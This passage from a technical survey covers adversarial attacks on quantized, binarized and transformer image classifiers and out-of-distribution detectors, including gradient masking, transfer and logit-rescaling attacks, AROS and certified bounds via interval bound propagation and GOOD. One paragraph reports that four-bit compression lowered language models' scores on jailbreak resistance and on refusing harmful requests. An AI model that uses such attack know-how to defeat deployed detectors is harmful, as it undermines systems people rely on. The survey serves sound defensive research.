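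An attacker can estimate the gradient through a single step with the straight-through estimator, which treats the step's slope as 1. In the example, this gives slopes of 0.6 and −0.5, both with the correct sign. The estimate is less reliable in a whole network. In *Attacking Binarized Neural Networks*, Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2017) trained a toy network with one layer of two-valued units and found that its estimated gradient had sharp edges and peaks. When they doubled the number of units, the gradient almost disappeared over most of the input space.

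Rounding only the weights creates no steps, because the activations still vary continuously with the input. It can mask gradients in another way, though, which Galloway and colleagues found in binarized networks, whose hidden weights and activations are all −1 or 1. Such weights are much larger than usual, and the logits of their digit classifier were about four times as large as those of a full-precision network. The slope of log pₖ with respect to the logit fⱼ is

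∂ log pₖ / ∂fⱼ = 1[j = k] − pⱼ

where 1[j = k] is 1 if j and k are the same class and 0 otherwise. An attack on a valid picture tries to lower log pₖ for the correct class k. With two classes and a lead of 5, the correct class has a probability of 99.3% and both slopes have a size of about 0.007. With a lead of 20, they shrink to about 0.000000002. PGD and FGSM use only the sign of the gradient, so small slopes do no harm until the computer's limited precision turns some of them into zero.

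Galloway and colleagues tested this explanation by adding a small learned multiplier that shrinks the activations in the hidden layers. They attacked each network directly with FGSM at a budget of 0.3 of the pixel range. They also trained a small substitute network to imitate its answers, attacked the substitute and transferred the altered pictures. These are the accuracies of their largest digit networks:

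| Network | Direct attack | Transferred attack |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 17% | 73% |
| Binarized | 78% | 39% |
| Binarized, with multiplier | 16% | 54% |

Without the multiplier, the binarized network did best under the direct attack and worst under the transferred one. A direct attack uses the target's own weights and should be stronger than a transferred one, so when it is less effective, gradient masking is the likely explanation. Adding the multiplier removed all of the apparent robustness to the direct attack, although the network was still binarized. Lin and colleagues found the same sign of masking in a two-bit network that applied the tanh function before rounding. After adversarial training, that network classified 71.0% of images correctly under direct PGD but 61.6% under transferred PGD.

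The Carlini–Wagner attack also gets around saturation. It works with the logits and looks for the smallest change in l2 length that alters the prediction. In tests by Galloway and colleagues, it reduced the accuracy of full-precision networks to almost zero within 100 iterations, but a binarized network still had 19% accuracy after 1,000. Drawing the weights of one layer at random on every pass left accuracy at 38%, because the gradient kept changing between steps. Lin and colleagues regard such randomness as another source of false security, and results from the transferred attack support this view. After PGD adversarial training, networks with random weights classified 56% to 78% of the transferred pictures correctly, compared with 95% to 96% for equivalent networks with fixed weights.

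Gupta and Ajanthan (2020), in *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*, found a much simpler fix for the attacker, which is to multiply all the logits by a positive constant before computing the loss. This changes the gradients but not the predicted class. They chose the constant to keep the gradients from vanishing in the softmax or during backpropagation to the input. A ResNet-18 with binarized weights had 27.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under ordinary PGD at 8/255, and 17.9% after 20 restarts. With rescaled logits, a single run reduced its accuracy to zero. The same change reduced the accuracy of a VGG-16 with binarized weights and activations from 78.0% to below 0.1%.

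Gradient-free attacks are a less reliable way around gradient masking. Square Attack left a ResNet-18 with binarized weights and activations at 21.5% accuracy, while rescaled PGD reduced it to below 0.1%. A network that withstands Square Attack could therefore still be masking its gradients. *Combinatorial Attacks on Binarized Neural Networks* (2018) presents an attack designed for binarized weights and activations, but Gupta and Ajanthan note that it does not scale beyond small networks for digit recognition.

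They also gave binarized and full-precision networks the same adversarial training. Under their strongest attacks, the full-precision network kept 47.2% accuracy and three binarized ones kept 39.3% to 42.1%. Without the masking, binarizing the weights appears to reduce robustness somewhat.

Saturation should hinder an OOD attack less than an attack on a valid picture. The OOD attacker tries to raise the probability of a class that starts low, where the formula above gives a slope close to 1 for that class's own logit. If the network is already certain of some other class, an attacker who will accept any class has already succeeded. A binarized network could therefore look robust around valid pictures while its gradients remain useful for attacks that start from OOD pictures, though none of these experiments tested that. Steps in the activations, by contrast, would hinder both attacks.

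### Direct and transferred attacks at ordinary bit widths

Most quantized networks in practical use have more than one bit. In *RobustMQ*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2023) attacked ImageNet classifiers directly, using four architectures, three methods of quantization-aware training and between two and eight bits for both weights and activations. These are their results for a ResNet18 with LSQ, a method that learns the spacing of the levels. The PGD budget was 0.5/255:

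| Bits | Clean accuracy | Under PGD | Under all attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66.0% | 33.0% | 3.7% |
| 4 | 70.5% | 21.3% | 1.8% |
| 6 | 71.1% | 17.5% | 1.5% |
| 8 | 71.3% | 16.2% | 1.4% |
| 32 | 71.1% | 14.0% | 1.3% |

Xiao and colleagues found that networks with fewer bits resisted attacks of up to 0.5/255 better, the reverse of what Lin and colleagues found. Lin and colleagues used an attack budget 16 times as large, so error amplification could explain both results. Xiao and colleagues also found that networks with fewer bits handled blur, noise and other corruptions worse. These corruptions change the input by much more than 0.5/255. At larger attack budgets, the accuracy of almost every network fell to nearly zero.

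But masking may account for part of the benefit. In the last column, a picture counts as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under every attack, including AutoAttack and versions of PGD with l1 and l2 budgets. By that measure, the two-bit network's advantage over full precision drops from 19 points to 2.4. Some of the drop may come from the change of norm, and some from attacks that succeed where ordinary PGD gets stuck. Xiao and colleagues did not use transferred attacks, which would have helped separate these two causes.

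Costa and Pinto (2024), in *David and Goliath*, compared direct and transferred attacks on networks small enough for microcontrollers, the chips in cheap sensors and appliances. The way these chips store numbers rules out exact gradients, so the direct attacks had to work from the network's outputs. For the transferred attacks, Costa and Pinto altered pictures to fool the 32-bit network and showed them to versions with 16 and 8 bits. The 8-bit CIFAR-10 network had 87.5% accuracy on clean pictures. A dash marks attacks that need gradients:

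| Attack | 32-bit, direct | 8-bit, direct | 8-bit, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZOO | 24.7% | 87.5% | 39.6% |
| Square Attack (l-infinity) | 6.1% | 82.3% | 29.9% |
| Boundary | 7.7% | 6.5% | 69.7% |
| GeoDA | 11.0% | 13.0% | 66.2% |
| DeepFool | 6.6% | – | 78.4% |
| AutoAttack | 7.1% | – | 9.8% |

ZOO estimates the gradient by changing a pixel value slightly and comparing the outputs. In the 8-bit network, rounding hid the differences, and the attack finished without altering any pictures. Rounding also made Square Attack's random changes harder to evaluate. The 16-bit network rounds in much finer steps, and the direct Square Attack reduced its accuracy to 16.4%.

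The Boundary attack needs only the predicted class, so flat outputs do not stop it. It starts from a picture that the network already misclassifies and moves it toward the original. Its changes were larger on the 8-bit network, with an average l2 length of 1.38, compared with 0.19 at 32 bits. Costa and Pinto conclude that lower precision moves pictures farther from the decision boundary, but their transfer results count against this. AutoAttack's pictures, with an average l2 change of 0.17, reduced the 8-bit network to 9.8% accuracy. Adversarial pictures therefore existed much closer to the originals than the ones the Boundary attack found, probably because its search stopped too early.

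*On Adversarial Robustness of Quantized Neural Networks Against Direct Attacks* (2024) draws a similar conclusion from 1- to 16-bit networks trained on digits and CIFAR-10. Some direct attacks still succeeded often but needed larger changes to the input, which the paper interprets as a degree of robustness. The same caution applies, because the size of the change an attack needs is only an upper limit on the distance to the nearest adversarial input.

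How well an attack transfers depends on how much it changes the picture. DeepFool looks for the smallest change that alters the prediction, so rounding can undo the attack by slightly shifting the decision boundary. The 8-bit network still classified 78.4% of DeepFool's pictures correctly. AutoAttack searches for a high error anywhere within the allowed perturbation, and its pictures remained effective after rounding.

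### OOD inputs

Hein and colleagues proved that confidence approaches 100% far from the training data, but their proof relies on logits that keep growing. Quantized activations have a maximum value, so if every hidden layer clamps them, the logits stop growing. The output far from the data then settles on a constant, which may still be a confident prediction. Clamping does not prevent attacks within the range of real images.

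The best evidence on OOD pictures with no attacker comes from *Understanding vision transformer quantization robustness through the lens of out-of-distribution detection* (Kuang and Wong, 2026). They applied post-training quantization to small vision transformers, which classify a picture by processing it as a set of patches. The detector used the network's confidence, with ImageNet as the in-distribution data. They measured AUPR-out, which is the share of rejected inputs that are OOD, averaged over different thresholds. Guessing would score about 17.5% in their tests.

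Reducing precision from full to four bits lowered AUPR-out by an average of 15.0 percentage points for the ViT model and 19.2 for DeiT3, both pretrained on ImageNet-22k, a much larger dataset than the usual 1,000-class ImageNet. Versions trained only on the 1,000-class set lost 9.5 and 12.0 points, respectively. Accuracy on valid images changed by less than 0.2 points at eight bits but fell by 12 to 17 points at four.

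Kuang and Wong suggest that large-scale pretraining makes OOD detection more fragile under coarse rounding. The best support comes from the two versions of ViT, which differ only in their data and training time, whereas the DeiT3 versions also differ in how images were altered during training. The pretrained ViT was still slightly better at four bits, but its lead over the other version fell from 7.6 points to 2.1. Some of the loss in OOD detection may also reflect worse classifiers overall, since among the three models with figures for both accuracy and AUPR-out, those that lost more accuracy also lost more AUPR-out.

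Compression can also affect the safety of language models. *UNICOMP* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) tested compressed versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Its robustness score covers natural noise in text and unfamiliar text, and its safety score covers jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), refusals of harmful requests and needless refusals of harmless ones. With three quantization methods, robustness scores were 97% to 104% of the original models' scores. With one of these methods, the four-bit GPTQ, safety scores fell to 84% of the original for Llama and 87% for Qwen. Across all the compression methods, including pruning, how well a model kept its ability at ordinary tasks was almost unrelated to how well it kept its safety. Neither score measures how far a small change to an OOD input can raise a classifier's confidence.

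None of these studies alters OOD inputs to raise a quantized network's confidence. The transfer results suggest that eight-bit rounding would offer little protection, because an attack that pushes confidence as high as possible is more like AutoAttack than DeepFool. At four bits or fewer, the quantized network may differ too much from the original for this to hold. A fair test would attack each OOD image both directly and through the full-precision network, and keep whichever result gave the higher confidence.

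## Transformers and other changes of architecture

Most of the networks attacked so far were convolutional, so each layer combined values from small neighbourhoods of the picture. A vision transformer cuts the picture into square patches, often 16 pixels wide, and turns each patch into a list of numbers. For each patch, its attention layers combine information from all the patches, in proportions that depend on what the patches contain. Because these proportions vary smoothly with the input, a transformer is not piecewise affine, so Hein and colleagues' theorem about confidence far from the data does not cover it. But the effects of small changes to thousands of pixel values can add up in a transformer too, so there is no obvious reason for small attacks to stop working.

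### Attacks on the best detectors of 2022

By 2022, large transformers had greatly improved the detection of near-OOD images. On a hard test with CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution data and CIFAR-10 as the OOD data, the best detectors had an AUROC of about 98%, compared with about 96% for people. *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (Fort, 2022) showed that tiny changes to the OOD images undid this progress.

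The main target was ViT-L/16, a large transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k (the collection that others call ImageNet-22k) and then trained further on CIFAR-100. The detector used the network's features z, the values that feed its last layer, and measured their Mahalanobis distance from each class k:

MDₖ(z) = (z − μₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μₖ)

Here μₖ is the average feature vector of the class, and Σ is a covariance matrix shared by all classes, so a difference counts more in directions where the features vary little. The detector rejects a picture if its nearest class is too far away. A variant, the relative Mahalanobis distance, subtracts the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training pictures.

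Fort also attacked the confidence score and a detector based on CLIP, a model that rates how well a picture matches a piece of text. The CLIP detector takes the picture's highest match score among the CIFAR-100 class names and subtracts its highest among the CIFAR-10 class names. It needs no training on either dataset, but someone has to name the OOD classes in advance.

The attack took 30 small gradient-sign steps to make each OOD picture look in-distribution. These are the AUROCs when no pixel value had changed by more than 1/255:

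| Detector | No attack | OOD pictures attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 94.3% | 27.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 98.0% | 41.3% |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 97.1% | 71.8% |
| CLIP with class names | 94.7% | below 10% |

Detection was no more robust for far-OOD pictures. With house numbers as the OOD data, the attack lowered the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance from 99.4% to 34.5%, and the relative version did only slightly better, at 43.2%. The attack ran for only 30 steps, so a stronger one would probably lower all these figures further. The test also used only 128 attacked pictures.

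Image resolution makes the transformer look more fragile than the CIFAR networks in earlier experiments. This ViT-L/16 takes images 384 pixels wide, so the 32-pixel CIFAR images have to be enlarged. Fort attacked the enlarged images, and the AUROC was 41.3%. When the attack changed the small originals instead, the AUROC was 93.1%. Enlarging turns each original pixel into a block of roughly 144 pixels, so an attacker who changes the original can only raise or lower the whole block together. If the gradients within a block have equal sizes and random signs, changing its pixels together typically has less than a tenth of the effect of changing them separately. The 41.3% figure applies to an attacker who can upload a full-size file, and the 93.1% figure to one whose images reach the system at 32 pixels.

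Combining two networks helped somewhat. Fort averaged the scores of a ViT-L/16 and a hybrid in which a ResNet-50 processes the picture before a transformer does. Both take pictures 224 pixels wide. The attacker knew both networks and targeted the average. With the Mahalanobis distance, the AUROC under attack was 56.1% for the transformer, 54.9% for the hybrid and 68.7% for the pair. With the relative distance, the pair reached 78.6%. Averaging helps because the two networks' gradients partly cancel. If their entries had equal sizes and independent signs, they would cancel at half of the pixel values, and the attacker would gain half as much.

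The hybrid was about as vulnerable as the pure transformer, but Fort did not attack a purely convolutional network. Mirzaei and Mathis (2024) later attacked several published detectors, including both kinds, in *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings*. With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data, they altered both the CIFAR-10 and the CIFAR-100 pictures by up to 8/255, using 1,000 PGD steps and ten random starts. VOS, a detector on a ResNet, fell from an AUROC of 87.9% to 4.2%, and CATEX, which uses CLIP's transformer, fell from 88.3% to 0.8%. ATD, which uses a wide residual network and, unlike the other two, trains on attacked pictures, kept an AUROC of 37.1%.

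The training made a large difference, while the choice between a ResNet and a transformer made almost none. But the attack budget was large enough to break both undefended detectors almost completely, so a modest advantage for either design would not have shown up.

### Separating the architecture from the training

Comparisons between transformers and convolutional networks are hard to interpret because transformers are usually trained on more data, for longer, and with more heavily altered pictures. *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (2021) reduced these differences by comparing DeiT-S, a small transformer, with ResNet-50, a convolutional network of similar size and accuracy. When the ResNet was trained with the transformer's methods, the two resisted attacks on valid pictures about equally well. The transformer still did better on unusual pictures of known classes, which the paper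 attributed to attention. *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (2022), however, reported that convolutional networks can match or beat transformers on such pictures if they adopt some of the transformers' design elements.

For OOD detection, Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022), in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, compared networks that had all been pretrained on ImageNet-21k and then trained on the usual 1,000 classes. The OOD pictures came from ImageNet-O, a collection of classes outside those 1,000. Nobody attacked the pictures. These are some of the results:

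| Network | Type | Weights (millions) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiT-R50x1 | Convolutional | 25 | 65.2% |
| BiT-R152x4 | Convolutional | 936 | 80.1% |
| ConvNeXt-B | Convolutional | 88 | 85.7% |
| ConvNeXt-XL | Convolutional | 348 | 90.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | Transformer | 86 | 79.9% |
| ViT-L/16 | Transformer | 304 | 90.6% |

The best network of each type scored almost the same, while the convolutional networks differed by 25 points. ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, takes much of its design from transformers but has no attention layers, so attention is not necessary for good detection.

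Pinto and colleagues argue that earlier studies exaggerated the transformers' lead by using AUPR, which, unlike AUROC, depends on whether OOD or in-distribution images count as the positive class. With OOD images as the positives (AUPR-out), BiT-R50x1 scores 23.3% and ViT-L/16 scores 64.6%. With in-distribution images as the positives, they score 90.2% and 97.9%.

The families shared pretraining data, but each kept its own training recipe, so they differed in more than architecture. Kuang and Wong found that pretraining on this larger collection made OOD detection more fragile at four bits. They also point out that the collection includes ImageNet-O, so the networks had already seen the supposedly unfamiliar pictures. Some networks may have benefited from this more than others.

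In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) instead kept the architecture fixed. They tested 56 ResNet-50 networks, all trained only on ImageNet, with 21 detectors and eight OOD datasets. The networks differed in how long they were trained, how the training images were altered, which loss was used, and whether training included adversarial attacks. The researchers retuned any adjustable detector settings for each network.

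Among networks with the same architecture, AUROC averaged over detectors and collections ranged from 70.6% to about 90%. The most accurate network classified 80.9% of valid pictures correctly but had an AUROC of 74.3%. Its training had compressed the features and changed the activation patterns that some detectors rely on. At the FPR95 threshold, ReAct, the activation-capping method, wrongly accepted 16.8% of a set of OOD wildlife and plant photographs with the standard network and 88.6% with this one. When two architectures are compared with a single detector, the difference can therefore come as much from how well the detector suits each network's training as from the architectures.

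The study also included networks adversarially trained at different l-infinity budgets, presumably on the 0 to 255 scale:

| Training budget | Accuracy | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.9% | 88.9% | 42.3% |
| 0.5 | 73.8% | 87.3% | 48.4% |
| 2 | 69.1% | 83.4% | 59.0% |
| 4 | 63.9% | 80.3% | 65.5% |
| 8 | 54.6% | 70.6% | 73.2% |

Krumpl and colleagues found that adversarial training steadily worsened the detection of OOD pictures. Accuracy also fell, so part of the decline in detection may reflect a worse classifier. But they used only unattacked OOD pictures, and adversarial training can improve detection under attack. In CIFAR-10 tests by Mirzaei and Mathis, it lowered the AUROC of the confidence score from 87.9% to 79.3% without an attack, but raised it from 0.0% to 16.0% with one.

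In a smaller experiment, Krumpl and colleagues tested four transformers trained only on ImageNet. The transformers were more accurate than the ResNets but no better at detecting OOD images. Detection methods that depend on particular activation patterns did especially badly on the transformers, perhaps because researchers had developed those methods on convolutional networks.

### Features that return to a stable point

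Neither family was designed to resist OOD attacks. Mirzaei and Mathis designed a detector, AROS, to do so. It starts with a wide residual network, adversarially trained on valid pictures, and removes the last layer to expose the features (also called embeddings). AROS needs no OOD pictures because it fits a Gaussian to the features of each class and draws improbable points from each Gaussian to serve as fake outliers.

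The features then pass through a neural ordinary differential equation, a layer that changes its state z continuously according to

dz/dt = h(z)

where h is a small trained network and t runs from 0 to 5. A final layer turns the end state into a probability that the picture is OOD. The weights of this layer are orthogonal, which is meant to keep the end states of valid pictures and outliers far apart.

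An equilibrium is a state where h(z) = 0, so nothing changes. It is stable if nearby states stay nearby, and asymptotically stable if they also return to it. Let A be the matrix of slopes of h at an equilibrium, with entries aᵢⱼ. By a theorem of Lyapunov, states close enough to the equilibrium return if every eigenvalue of A has a negative real part. This holds whenever, for each row i,

aᵢᵢ < 0 and |aᵢᵢ| > Σ |aᵢⱼ| over all j ≠ i

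The training loss pushes h toward satisfying this condition and the features toward an equilibrium. If training achieves both, a small change to the features should fade before it reaches the final layer.

A layer that evolves its input by a differential equation can, like rounding, erase some changes and magnify others. For example, the equation dz/dt = z − z³ has stable equilibria at −1 and 1. Suppose valid pictures end near −1 and OOD pictures near 1. If an attack moves an OOD picture's starting value from 0.8 to 0.5, the picture still ends at almost exactly 1, so the attack fails. But if the attack moves the starting value from 0.1 to −0.1, the picture ends near −1 instead of 1, and a change of 0.2 has grown to about 2.

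Lyapunov's theorem also does not give the size of the region from which states return, and it concerns changes to features, not pixels. AROS therefore has no certificate, unlike CCU and the later ProoD, which adds a separate certified detector.

AROS nevertheless has much higher measured robustness than earlier detectors. With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data and CIFAR-100 as the OOD data, its AUROC was 88.2% without an attack and 80.1% when PGD altered images from both by up to 8/255. The best earlier detector in the same test had 37.8%. AutoAttack lowered AROS to 78.9%, and Adaptive AutoAttack lowered it to 76.4%. With the two datasets swapped, its AUROC was 74.3% without an attack and 65.2% under Adaptive AutoAttack.

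Mirzaei and Mathis also replaced one component at a time, with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data:

| Version | No attack | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Full AROS | 88.2% | 80.1% |
| Ordinary loss instead of the stability loss | 81.4% | 17.6% |
| Features from ordinary training | 90.1% | 56.7% |
| Ordinary final layer | 85.6% | 67.3% |
| Random noise as fake outliers | 85.3% | 76.5% |

The stability loss matters most, and a differential equation alone gives little protection. In a separate comparison, a classifier built around a differential equation but without stability training had an AUROC of only 10.6% under attack when the confidence score was used.

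PGD was adaptive in one important respect, since it followed the gradient through the whole detector to its final score. Adaptive AutoAttack is a general-purpose attack that adjusts its own search, and it was not designed for this defence. Gradient masking is a concern here because a layer that draws nearby states together also flattens the output. In the one-dimensional example, the slope of the end state with respect to the starting value is about 0.00009 at 0.8. Slopes this small can vanish in the computer's limited precision, as in binarized networks. Square Attack, the gradient-free part of AutoAttack, also gets little guidance from a flat output.

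The version of AROS with ordinarily trained features gives a more specific reason for doubt. It kept an AUROC of 56.7%, although such features usually offer almost no resistance at 8/255 and ATD lost almost all its robustness when Azizmalayeri and colleagues made the same substitution. AROS's added layers receive only the features, so they cannot tell an OOD picture from a valid one if an attacker makes the OOD picture's features match. It seems more likely that PGD missed many successful attacks than that the added layers made these features robust.

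All the attacks that Mirzaei and Mathis report target the detector's score. An attacker could instead alter an OOD picture until its features match those of a CIFAR-10 photograph. The gradient would not pass through the differential equation, so the flattening could not hide it. The full version of AROS might withstand this attack better because its features come from adversarial training. But that training used only valid pictures, and Sehwag and colleagues found that robustness gained this way carries over poorly to OOD ones.

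## GOOD: a bound on confidence from interval arithmetic

The evidence for AROS, and for most of the other defences so far, is that attacks on them failed. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) shows that an attack can fail even when an adversarial example exists. In its example, 200 steps of PGD with ten random restarts, within a budget of 0.1, failed to make a small convolutional network misclassify a handwritten eight. An exhaustive search within the same budget then found an altered eight that the network classified as a two.

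An attack with 500 steps and five restarts computes the network's output for only about 2,500 pictures, while the allowed region around a CIFAR-10-sized picture has 2³⁰⁷² corners alone. The highest confidence an attack finds is therefore a lower bound on the highest confidence in that region. Better attacks can raise this lower bound, but failed attacks can't establish an upper bound, however many are run.

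A certificate's proof covers the whole region of changes within the budget. If the proved limit on an OOD picture's confidence is below the detector's threshold, the detector rejects every altered version in that region, including those from attacks that nobody has invented yet. The certificate holds only for that picture and budget, and does not cover other kinds of change, such as rotation. It also cannot be used to tell whether an incoming picture has already been altered. Researchers compute certificates for a set of test pictures to learn how badly a detector could do on them.

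Bitterwolf and colleagues designed GOOD (Guaranteed Out-Of-distribution Detection) for the small per-pixel changes to photographs that CCU could not usefully certify.

### Ranges instead of numbers

Finding the exact maximum is computationally hard. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) used one of the best exact verification systems, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per picture. Checking the CIFAR-10 networks from a single training method took 1,311 hours. Interval bound propagation (IBP) gives up exactness for speed and needs only about as much computation as running the network twice.

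IBP replaces every number in the network with a range, which has a centre μ and a radius r. For the input, the centres are the pixel values and every radius is ε. An affine layer computes each output as a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. An input can be up to r above or below its centre, so with a weight w it can move the sum by up to |w| · r in either direction. The sum is largest when every input moves in the direction that raises it. For the whole layer, this gives

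new centre = Wμ + b

new radius = |W| r

where W holds the weights, b the constants, and |W| the absolute values of the weights. Convolutional layers are affine too, so the same rule applies.

A ReLU never decreases when its input rises, so IBP applies it to both ends of the range. A range from −0.2 to 0.3 becomes 0 to 0.3, and a range entirely below zero becomes exactly zero. The resulting ranges are the inputs to the next layer.

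The toy network from the theorem on growing confidence has h₁ = max(0, 0.9x₁ − 0.4x₂), h₂ = max(0, 0.3x₁ + 0.8x₂), f₁ = 1.2h₁ − 0.4h₂ and f₂ = −1.0h₁ + 0.6h₂. At (0.5, 0.5), the sums inside the two hidden units are 0.25 and 0.55. With ε = 0.1, their radii are 0.1 · (0.9 + 0.4) = 0.13 and 0.1 · (0.3 + 0.8) = 0.11. The hidden units therefore lie in these ranges:

h₁ in [0.12, 0.38] and h₂ in [0.44, 0.66]

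Both ranges are above zero, so the ReLU leaves them unchanged. The logit gap f₁ − f₂ is 2.2h₁ − h₂, which is largest when h₁ is high and h₂ is low:

2.2 · 0.38 − 0.44 = 0.396

The gap in the other direction, f₂ − f₁, has the same limit. Confidence is 0.5 at the starting point, and IBP proves that it is at most 1/(1 + exp(−0.396)) = 0.598 anywhere within the budget.

The true maximum is 0.583, which the attacker reaches at (0.6, 0.4), where the hidden units are 0.38 and 0.50 and the gap is 0.336. IBP tracks the range of each hidden unit separately, without accounting for their shared inputs. The first unit reaches 0.38 only at (0.6, 0.4) and the second falls to 0.44 only at (0.4, 0.4), so no single input gives both values.

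The extra 0.06 comes entirely from how IBP handles x₁. With these weights, raising x₁ increases the gap through h₁ with a slope of 1.98 and decreases it through h₂ with a slope of 0.3. The true slope is the difference, 1.68, but IBP adds the two sizes and gets 2.28. Multiplying the excess slope of 0.6 by the budget of 0.1 gives the 0.06. Raising x₂ lowers the gap through both paths, so x₂ adds no error.

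### The confidence bound

With more than two classes, the bound needs a limit for each pair. Let uₖⱼ be IBP's upper limit on fₖ − fⱼ anywhere within the budget, with uₖₖ = 0. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax by exp(fₖ) turns the probability of class k into 1 divided by the sum of exp(−(fₖ − fⱼ)) over all classes j. Replacing each gap with its upper limit can only raise the result, so for an OOD picture z and any change δ within the budget, the confidence satisfies

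Conf(z + δ) ≤ maxₖ 1 / Σⱼ exp(−uₖⱼ)

For example, if there are ten classes and no logit can exceed another by more than 0.97, confidence is at most 22.7%, the same limit that Bitterwolf and colleagues proved for the chimpanzee photograph.

GOOD computes each uₖⱼ directly from the last hidden layer, by subtracting the weights for class j from those for class k before applying the intervals. Suppose two logits are 1.2h and 1.0h, with h between 0.12 and 0.38. Bounding the logits separately would allow a gap of up to 1.2 · 0.38 − 1.0 · 0.12 = 0.336. Subtracting first leaves 0.2h, which is at most 0.076. In the toy network, the two calculations happen to give the same bound.

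Some slack remains even if every uₖⱼ is exact, because the formula uses class k's largest possible lead over every other class at once. The attacker may need a different change to the picture to reach each of those leads.

### Training the network to suit the bound

IBP is nearly useless on a network that was not trained for it. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) measures the tightness of IBP's bounds by dividing the width of the exact output range by the width of IBP's range. The toy network's logit gap has a tightness of 0.336/0.396, or 0.85. For a small CIFAR-10 network adversarially trained at 2/255, the tightness was 0.001, so IBP's range was about a thousand times too wide. Training the same architecture on IBP's own bounds raised the tightness to 0.80. Gowal and colleagues had already found that such training makes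 the bounds accurate. For their CIFAR-10 network at 8/255, IBP proved that an attacker could cause errors on at most 68.4% of test photographs, and a far slower solver lowered this bound only to 68.0%.

GOOD trains on bounds too, but only for the outliers. It minimizes

E_in [ −log pᵧ(x) ] + λ · E_out [ log( u(z)²/2 + 1 ) ]

where u(z) is the largest of all the limits uₖⱼ for the outlier z. The first term is ordinary training on unaltered valid pictures. The second is zero only if every class has the same logit throughout the region around the outlier. ACET's loss has a similar form, but it uses the worst picture that PGD happens to find, whereas u(z) covers every picture within the budget.

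The loss uses a logarithm because u(z) can start out thousands of times larger than the loss on valid pictures. With the logarithm, a u(z) of 1,000 adds only 13.1 to the loss. When u(z) is small, the term is close to u(z)²/2, so reducing u(z) further still lowers the loss.

On CIFAR-10 and house numbers, Bitterwolf and colleagues found that training still failed if they added the outlier term at full strength from the start. The network gave every class the same probability on every picture, including valid ones, and never recovered. So they started from a network trained with CEDA and raised ε and λ gradually over the first 200 to 300 of 900 passes through the training data.

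### Leaving out the hardest outliers

The outliers were 50 million pictures from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small photographs from the web. Bitterwolf and colleagues removed CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which are subsets of this collection, but other pictures of the CIFAR-10 classes remained. If one of these shows a truck, the network cannot keep its confidence low everywhere around that truck while staying confident about very similar trucks in CIFAR-10, so it can only reduce the loss by lowering its confidence on both.

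The quantile version of GOOD avoids this by not requiring a guarantee for every outlier. It sorts the 128 outliers in each training batch by worst-case loss and applies that loss only to the share q with the lowest values. For the rest, it sets ε to zero in the same formula, which still encourages low confidence on the unaltered picture but ignores possible attacks. GOOD₈₀ uses the worst-case loss for 80% of the outliers, or 102 per batch, and GOOD₁₀₀ uses it for all of them.

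The sorting sets aside the pictures with the highest bounds, whether or not they are mislabelled trucks. A bound may be high because the picture resembles a valid one or because the intervals are loose.

### Results on CIFAR-10

The true worst-case AUROC lies between the guaranteed and attacked figures, apart from a small sampling error. The error arises because Bitterwolf and colleagues attacked up to 1,000 pictures from each source but computed guarantees for whole test sets.

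These are their results for networks trained on CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 as the OOD data and ε = 0.01. All the networks have the same architecture:

| Network | Accuracy | AUROC, no attack | AUROC, attacked | AUROC, guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.1% | 84.3% | 13.0% | 0% |
| Outlier exposure | 90.7% | 92.4% | 11.0% | 0% |
| ACET | 89.3% | 90.7% | 74.5% | 0% |
| GOOD₂₀ | 88.5% | 90.3% | 32.4% | 11.8% |
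| GOOD₆₀ | 90.2% | 88.6% | 42.6% | 34.9% |
| GOOD₈₀ | 90.1% | 85.6% | 48.2% | 42.3% |
| GOOD₁₀₀ | 90.1% | 70.0% | 54.7% | 54.2% |

GOOD₈₀'s guaranteed AUROC of 42.3% is well above the 11.0% that outlier exposure scored under an actual attack. No future attack can reverse that order on these test pictures, because GOOD₈₀ cannot fall below 42.3% and a better attack would only lower outlier exposure's score.

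But 42.3% is still worse than guessing, which would give 50%. GOOD₈₀ scores below 50% even under the attacks tested in the paper. GOOD₁₀₀ scores slightly above 50%, but is much worse than an ordinary network at detecting unaltered CIFAR-100 pictures. Bitterwolf and colleagues consider GOOD₈₀ the best compromise, which is reasonable if most OOD pictures arrive unaltered.

The guarantee is weak because it allows GOOD₈₀ to be about as confident, on average, on an altered CIFAR-100 picture as on a valid CIFAR-10 photograph. Its average confidence on unaltered CIFAR-100 pictures was 23.1%, but the average certified limit was 64.4%. Its average confidence on valid CIFAR-10 photographs was 64.1%, compared with 95.1% for an ordinary network.

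ACET did far better than GOOD under attack, and its guaranteed AUROC was 0% only because IBP's bounds are so loose on such a network. But Meinke and colleagues broke a retrained version of ACET, and ACET's advantage over GOOD also depended on the attack budget. When Bitterwolf and colleagues tripled ε to 0.03 without retraining, ACET's AUROC under attack fell to 34.5%, while GOOD₁₀₀ still had a guaranteed AUROC of 46.5%.

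Far-OOD photographs were not reliably easier to certify. GOOD₈₀'s guaranteed AUROC was 55.2% for photographs of classrooms and 38.0% for house numbers, even though its AUROC on unaltered house numbers was 94.0%. For uniform noise, the guaranteed AUROC was 95.3%.

### Digits and house numbers

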